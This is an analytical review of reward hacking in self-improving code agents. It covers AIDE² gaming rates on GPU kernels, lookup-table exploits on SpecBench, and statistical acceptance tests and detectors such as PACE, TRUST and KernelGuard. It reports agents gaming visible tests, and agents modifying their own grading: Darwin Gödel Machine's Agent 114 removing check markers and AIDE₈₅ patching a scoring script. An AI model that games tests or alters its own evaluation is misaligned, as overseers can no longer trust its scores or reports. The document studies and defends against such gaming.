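Selection raises gaming only if candidates that game do better on the score that decides their survival. AIDE² selected its agents by a score they never saw, and gaming fell. On GPU kernels, which the loop never used for selection, AIDE₀ gamed the test in 55% of cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39% and AIDE₈₅ in 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's human-built production agent. This is the best evidence so far that gaming need not build up along a lineage, but the experiment was small and its result has several possible explanations.

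### From an isolated test to a training run

Srikanth and colleagues gave each agent 20 steps to write faster replacements (kernels) for standard components of neural networks. The agent optimized each kernel's speed in isolation and had to keep its output correct. The team then inserted the kernels into the training code of three models (the language model GPT-2 and two image models) and measured how much of the speed-up remained. This gave 38 cases, each pairing one kernel with one model. The team averaged the speed-ups in isolation and in training over three runs.

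Under the criterion described earlier, a kernel that was more than 2% faster in isolation counted as gaming if it crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. If "half" refers to the gain, a kernel that is 40% faster in isolation must be at least 20% faster in training to avoid counting as gaming.

As noted earlier, small operations are a problem for this kind of test. If an operation takes up a share f of the training time and its kernel runs s times as fast, training as a whole runs

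1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With s = 1.4, an honest kernel would pass only if its operation took up at least 58% of the training time. If the team timed the whole training loop, some of the cases it counted as gaming were probably sound kernels for small operations.

The percentages are also out of all 38 cases, including any that could not count as gaming because the agent found no speed-up. Suppose one agent speeds up 30 kernels and 21 of these gains vanish in training, while another speeds up 17 and 12 of the gains vanish. About 70% of each agent's gains are false, but their gaming rates are 55% and 32%. Srikanth and colleagues do not report how many kernels each agent sped up, so an agent could have a lower gaming rate simply because it sped up fewer kernels.

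### How a hidden score can work against gaming

An AIDE² agent that submits programs gamed to the visible tests gets a poor held-out grade and leaves no descendants. With SpecBench's two C programs, an agent that submitted the table of stored answers would get a held-out score of 0, and one that submitted the genuine compiler would get 0.43. If the selection benchmark had 20 tasks (an invented number), that difference would change the agent's grade by about 0.02, twice the average gain of an accepted rewrite in AIDE². But an exploit that lowered the score on one task by 0.05 would lower the grade by only 0.0025, which is less than the noise. Selection on a hidden score should therefore remove large exploits and have little effect on small ones.

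The kernel result needs a further explanation, because no task in the loop penalised a kernel for being fast only in isolation. Selection could have reduced kernel gaming only through some trait that also helps on the selection tasks, such as a preference for simple and robust code, but nobody has identified such a trait in AIDE₈₅. Animal breeders use the term "correlated response" for the change in one trait caused by selection for another that shares its causes.

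The loop also tried and rejected more direct defences. At least five rewrites let the agent prefer the second-best program or override a near-tie, and the best of them scored 0.007 below the incumbent. Another rewrite treated a program as possibly overfitted if the search kept returning to it, and scored 0.004 below the incumbent. Both differences are within the noise, so these defences showed no measurable advantage on the hidden grade.

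### Thirty-eight cases and one lineage

The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of cases. The last column treats the cases as independent.

| Agent | Cases of gaming | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 21 of 38 | 55% | 40% to 70% |
| AIDE₄₇ | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26% to 55% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 12 of 38 | 32% | 19% to 47% |
| Production agent | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26% to 55% |

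The fall from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is 24 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 45 points. AIDE₈₅ differs from both AIDE₄₇ and the production agent by only three cases, which could easily be chance.

All the agents worked on the same cases, so a paired comparison would be more precise. Its result depends on how many cases changed in each direction. If gaming stopped in nine cases and started in none, the p-value would be 0.004. If it stopped in 15 and started in six, the p-value would be 0.08. The published rates fit both possibilities.

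The cases are also not independent. The same kernel can appear with up to three models, so 38 cases could come from as few as 13 kernels. For example, a kernel that omits the calculations needed for training would probably fail with every model. If each kernel appeared twice and the two results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the fall would widen to −3 to 50 points, which includes no change.

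The other problem is that all three agents come from one lineage, which testing on more kernels would not solve. If the gaming rate drifted up or down at random between the measured agents, it would fall twice in a row a quarter of the time. Srikanth and colleagues completed two more runs of AIDE² and six 50-step runs that started from AIDE₄₇. Testing the final agents of those runs on the same kernels would show whether the fall is typical.

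The figures have also changed since Weco first announced them. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an article about the company's July announcement, gives 63% for the starting agent, 34% for AIDE₈₅ and 42% for the production agent. Out of 38 cases, these would be 24, 13 and 16. The September paper reports one to three fewer cases for each agent and does not explain the change. The order of the agents is the same, but revisions of this size matter when some of the comparisons depend on three cases.

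Weco also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers a product that runs the AIDE search on customers' code. A company profile by AI Engineer reports that Weco raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. To its credit, the team published the less favourable revised figures, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test.

### Selection or the edits themselves

Even if the fall is real, selection may not have caused it. Srikanth and colleagues state that one cannot tell from the rates which rewrites changed the agents' behaviour.

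One possible cause is the reminder in AIDE₈₅'s prompts that a private data split decides the score. The model that rewrote the agents evidently had information about the private score, and any experienced machine-learning engineer might add such a warning. The rewriting model's tendencies could therefore have introduced the reminder and reduced gaming even if the loop had kept rewrites at random, which would be favourable transmission bias. A second safeguard makes the model try again when its code has fewer than 40 characters, but this catches only empty or unfinished programs.

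The new search policy may also explain the lower rate of gaming. AIDE₀ keeps editing its best program, whereas AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among several strategies, so it probably makes fewer successive edits to any one kernel in 20 steps. In the kernel experiment by Zhao and colleagues, gaming was more common after 100 steps than after ten. Shallower search alone might therefore reduce gaming, although it might also find fewer real improvements.

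Some inexpensive experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could delete the reminder from AIDE₈₅, add it to AIDE₀ and retest both. They could also check whether rejected rewrites game as little as accepted rewrites of the same parent. If so, the edits explain the fall better than selection does. Repeating the whole run with the visible score deciding which agents survive would be the most direct test, but it would cost much more.

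### A repair that raises the grade

AIDE₈₅'s patch to a scoring script stops a single failed test case from crashing the whole held-out evaluation of one task. The agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues consider this a case of AIDE² repairing the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The patch probably made the score more accurate. Suppose a solution passes 19 out of 20 cases. If a crash sets the whole score to zero, the patch raises it to 0.95, which is much closer to the solution's real quality. But the solution itself is no better than before, and selection favoured an agent that had changed how it was graded.

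The patch could have raised the grade considerably. In a benchmark of 20 tasks, raising one task's score from 0 to 0.95 would add 0.048 to the average, nearly two thirds of the whole gain in the main run. The real contribution may be far smaller, since the crash may have been rare, and Srikanth and colleagues do not report how often it happened. The patch is unlikely to explain the gains on the outside benchmarks, because the faulty script belonged to one of the selection tasks.

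Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine also changed its own measurement, by removing the markers that a check relied on. That change made the measurement worse, whereas the AIDE₈₅ patch made it better. Both raised the score, so selecting on score alone would keep both.

The patch also means that an agent's code could affect a held-out evaluation. If the patch could stop a crash, other code might change a result. It would be safer to let agents report such faults, have a person repair the script outside the loop, and then regrade the incumbent and its rivals with the repaired script.

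### Self-critique and broader visible tests

Two other remedies try to improve the search itself and don't use the hidden score for selection. Zhao and colleagues tested self-critique (the "retrospection" described earlier) in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which SpecBench reprints. The table gives the share of runs that counted as gaming in each setting.

| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
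|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| With a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

(The kernel rates are not comparable with those of AIDE², because this study used 100 steps, other models and a different definition of gaming.)

Each kernel figure comes from 387 runs, so independent errors would rarely produce a difference of 17 points. But runs on the same task are not independent, and anything that affected a whole batch, such as hardware load, could have changed the timings. The improvement was largest for GPT-5.1-Codex and smaller and more variable for the other two models. On ALE-Bench, the rise from 44% to 65% is hard to dismiss, although each figure comes from 90 runs on only ten problems.

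Self-critique probably has uneven effects because it changes what the model writes but not what the search keeps. If five candidates follow the warning and a sixth doesn't, the sixth can still become the next parent by getting the highest visible score. On ALE-Bench, gaming meant improving on the visible test instances without improving on the full hidden set. The model has no hidden instances to check against, so when it tries to correct the problem, it may just produce a different overfitted program.

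The other remedy is to broaden the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues compared SpecBench's usual tests of single features with two larger suites. One added tests of combined features, and the other added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. The gaming gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. The team suggests that the compiler's larger suite placed conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the code.

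The SQL result is less certain than it looks because that task has only 11 held-out tests. One test changes the score by 9 points in any one run, and the whole improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap can also shrink without any real improvement, because a visible score that includes the new, harder tests may fall while the held-out score stays the same. Developers who try this remedy should therefore check the held-out score as well as the gap.

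### How a hidden score wears out

A held-out score becomes less reliable when a loop uses it for selection over many rounds. Some useless changes will beat the current best version by luck, and every use of the score reveals a little about the hidden tests. After enough rounds, the selected versions may suit those tests better than the task in general.

In *PACE*, independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whatever reaches significance. ZayxShawn measured the effect with small language models that edited their own prompts for solving arithmetic problems. The loop kept any edit that raised the score on 40 hidden problems. ZayxShawn used 120 separate problems, which never influenced the loop, to measure whether each accepted edit had really helped.

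In one version, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. The loop accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of these did not help on the separate problems. In the other version, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were useless or harmful. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

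None of these edits needs to involve a trick, so the experiment illustrates well how a grade can become less reliable through luck alone. The case is extreme because it used only 40 problems and models with at most 3 billion parameters. AIDE² averages over several tasks and repeated runs, so its grade should become unreliable more slowly.

The AIDE² selection tasks may have become a less reliable measure of progress as the agents improved. Between AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ the grade kept rising, but only one of the four outside benchmarks clearly improved. The six later runs that started from AIDE₄₇ also ended at average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, close to the main run's 0.778, so the tasks may no longer distinguish well between agents at that level. The agents may instead have reached the limit of what Gemini 3 Flash could do with any scaffold.

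ZayxShawn considers several obvious remedies inadequate for a long-running loop. A larger test set only delays the problem. A standard correction for multiple tests requires knowing the number of tests in advance and may reject real improvements. Using new test problems in every round works only for developers with a steady supply of them.

### Requiring more evidence before a change

Several groups therefore propose replacing "keep it if the score went up" with a statistical test. PACE, the method ZayxShawn proposes, compares the new version and the incumbent on the same problems and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It treats the rest as a series of bets:

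E ← E × 1.5 if only the new version succeeds

E ← E × 0.5 if only the incumbent succeeds

The evidence E starts at 1, and the loop accepts the new version when E reaches 20. This takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the new version is no better, the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the loop checks.

In the experiment with the harmful instruction, PACE accepted only the one real improvement. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule, because it could stop early. But it misses small gains. If a new version wins on six problems and loses on four, E is only 0.7. When ZayxShawn reduced the size of the available improvement, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18.

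The 5% limit also applies to each proposal separately, so among 99 useless proposals, up to five could still pass on average. The guarantee does not fully cover repeatedly using the same problems to write new proposals, and ZayxShawn treats this as a question for experiment.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, try to control errors over a whole run. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are worse than the incumbent by more than a chosen tolerance. It allocates an error budget over the rounds, and a language model helps decide which proposals get an easier test.

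TRUST also includes a direct correction for wear. It converts the difference between two versions on a task to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal performance, and compares the result with

required level = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

where ε is the tolerated loss, ζ is the probability that the next task has already served in an earlier test, and β is the strength of the correction. With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the level is 0.49 for a new task and 0.54 for one that the loop has certainly used before. Evidence from old tasks then accumulates only if the new version leads by more than 8 points on average.

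Old tasks become common quickly. If each round draws 50 tasks from a pool of 200, about 94% of the pool will have been used after ten rounds. The guarantee then depends mostly on the correction, and it holds only if β is at least as large as the bias that reuse creates. Developers have to choose β, but they cannot easily measure that bias without new data.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a greedy rule made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final score of the methods they compared, so stricter acceptance need not slow progress.

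Other proposals differ mainly in how they obtain and use evidence. *SGM* (2025) describes testing a candidate on observations drawn after the loop has chosen it, and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divides a fixed error budget into ever smaller portions so that the loop can run indefinitely. Its statistical components are established methods, but the paper does not prove that combining them is safe when the agent writing the proposals can exploit any remaining weakness.

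All these statistical tests protect against luck, but they help against gaming only if the score they examine would expose the exploit. On SpecBench's 46 visible compiler tests, the table of stored answers passes about 45 and the genuine compiler about 24, so PACE would accept the table after roughly eight to ten tests on which the two differ.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

With a fixed evaluator, improvement slows or stalls once the agent has learned everything the evaluator can distinguish. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, similarly argue that the level at which a system stops improving depends both on the system and on how well its developers measure improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method from researchers at Cambridge, Nvidia and Flower Labs that is meant to overcome this limit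 by letting the evaluators evolve together with the agents.

This approach moves part of the problem to the choice of evaluators, because a poor criterion for choosing them could favour ones that are easy to satisfy. Grades from different evaluators are also not directly comparable, so the loop has to grade the incumbent again whenever the evaluator changes.

People can also update an evaluator by hand as they discover new tricks, but some checks for GPU kernels don't require knowing the trick. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the limits of the hardware. In its example, multiplying two large matrices requires about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 processor, with a peak rate of roughly 990 trillion operations per second, needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to do them. A kernel that appears to finish in 0.05 milliseconds cannot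 have done the full calculation. The check would not catch a kernel that does the full calculation but is fast only in isolation.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* reports on a system that combines such limits with expert-written rules and a language model that looks for new exploits. When the model identifies one with high confidence, the system turns the finding into an automatic rule that takes little compute to run. In three kernel competitions over 32 days, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. However, there was no comparison group, and participants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. Some may also have moved to exploits that neither the rules nor the model could recognise, which the 0.37% would not include.
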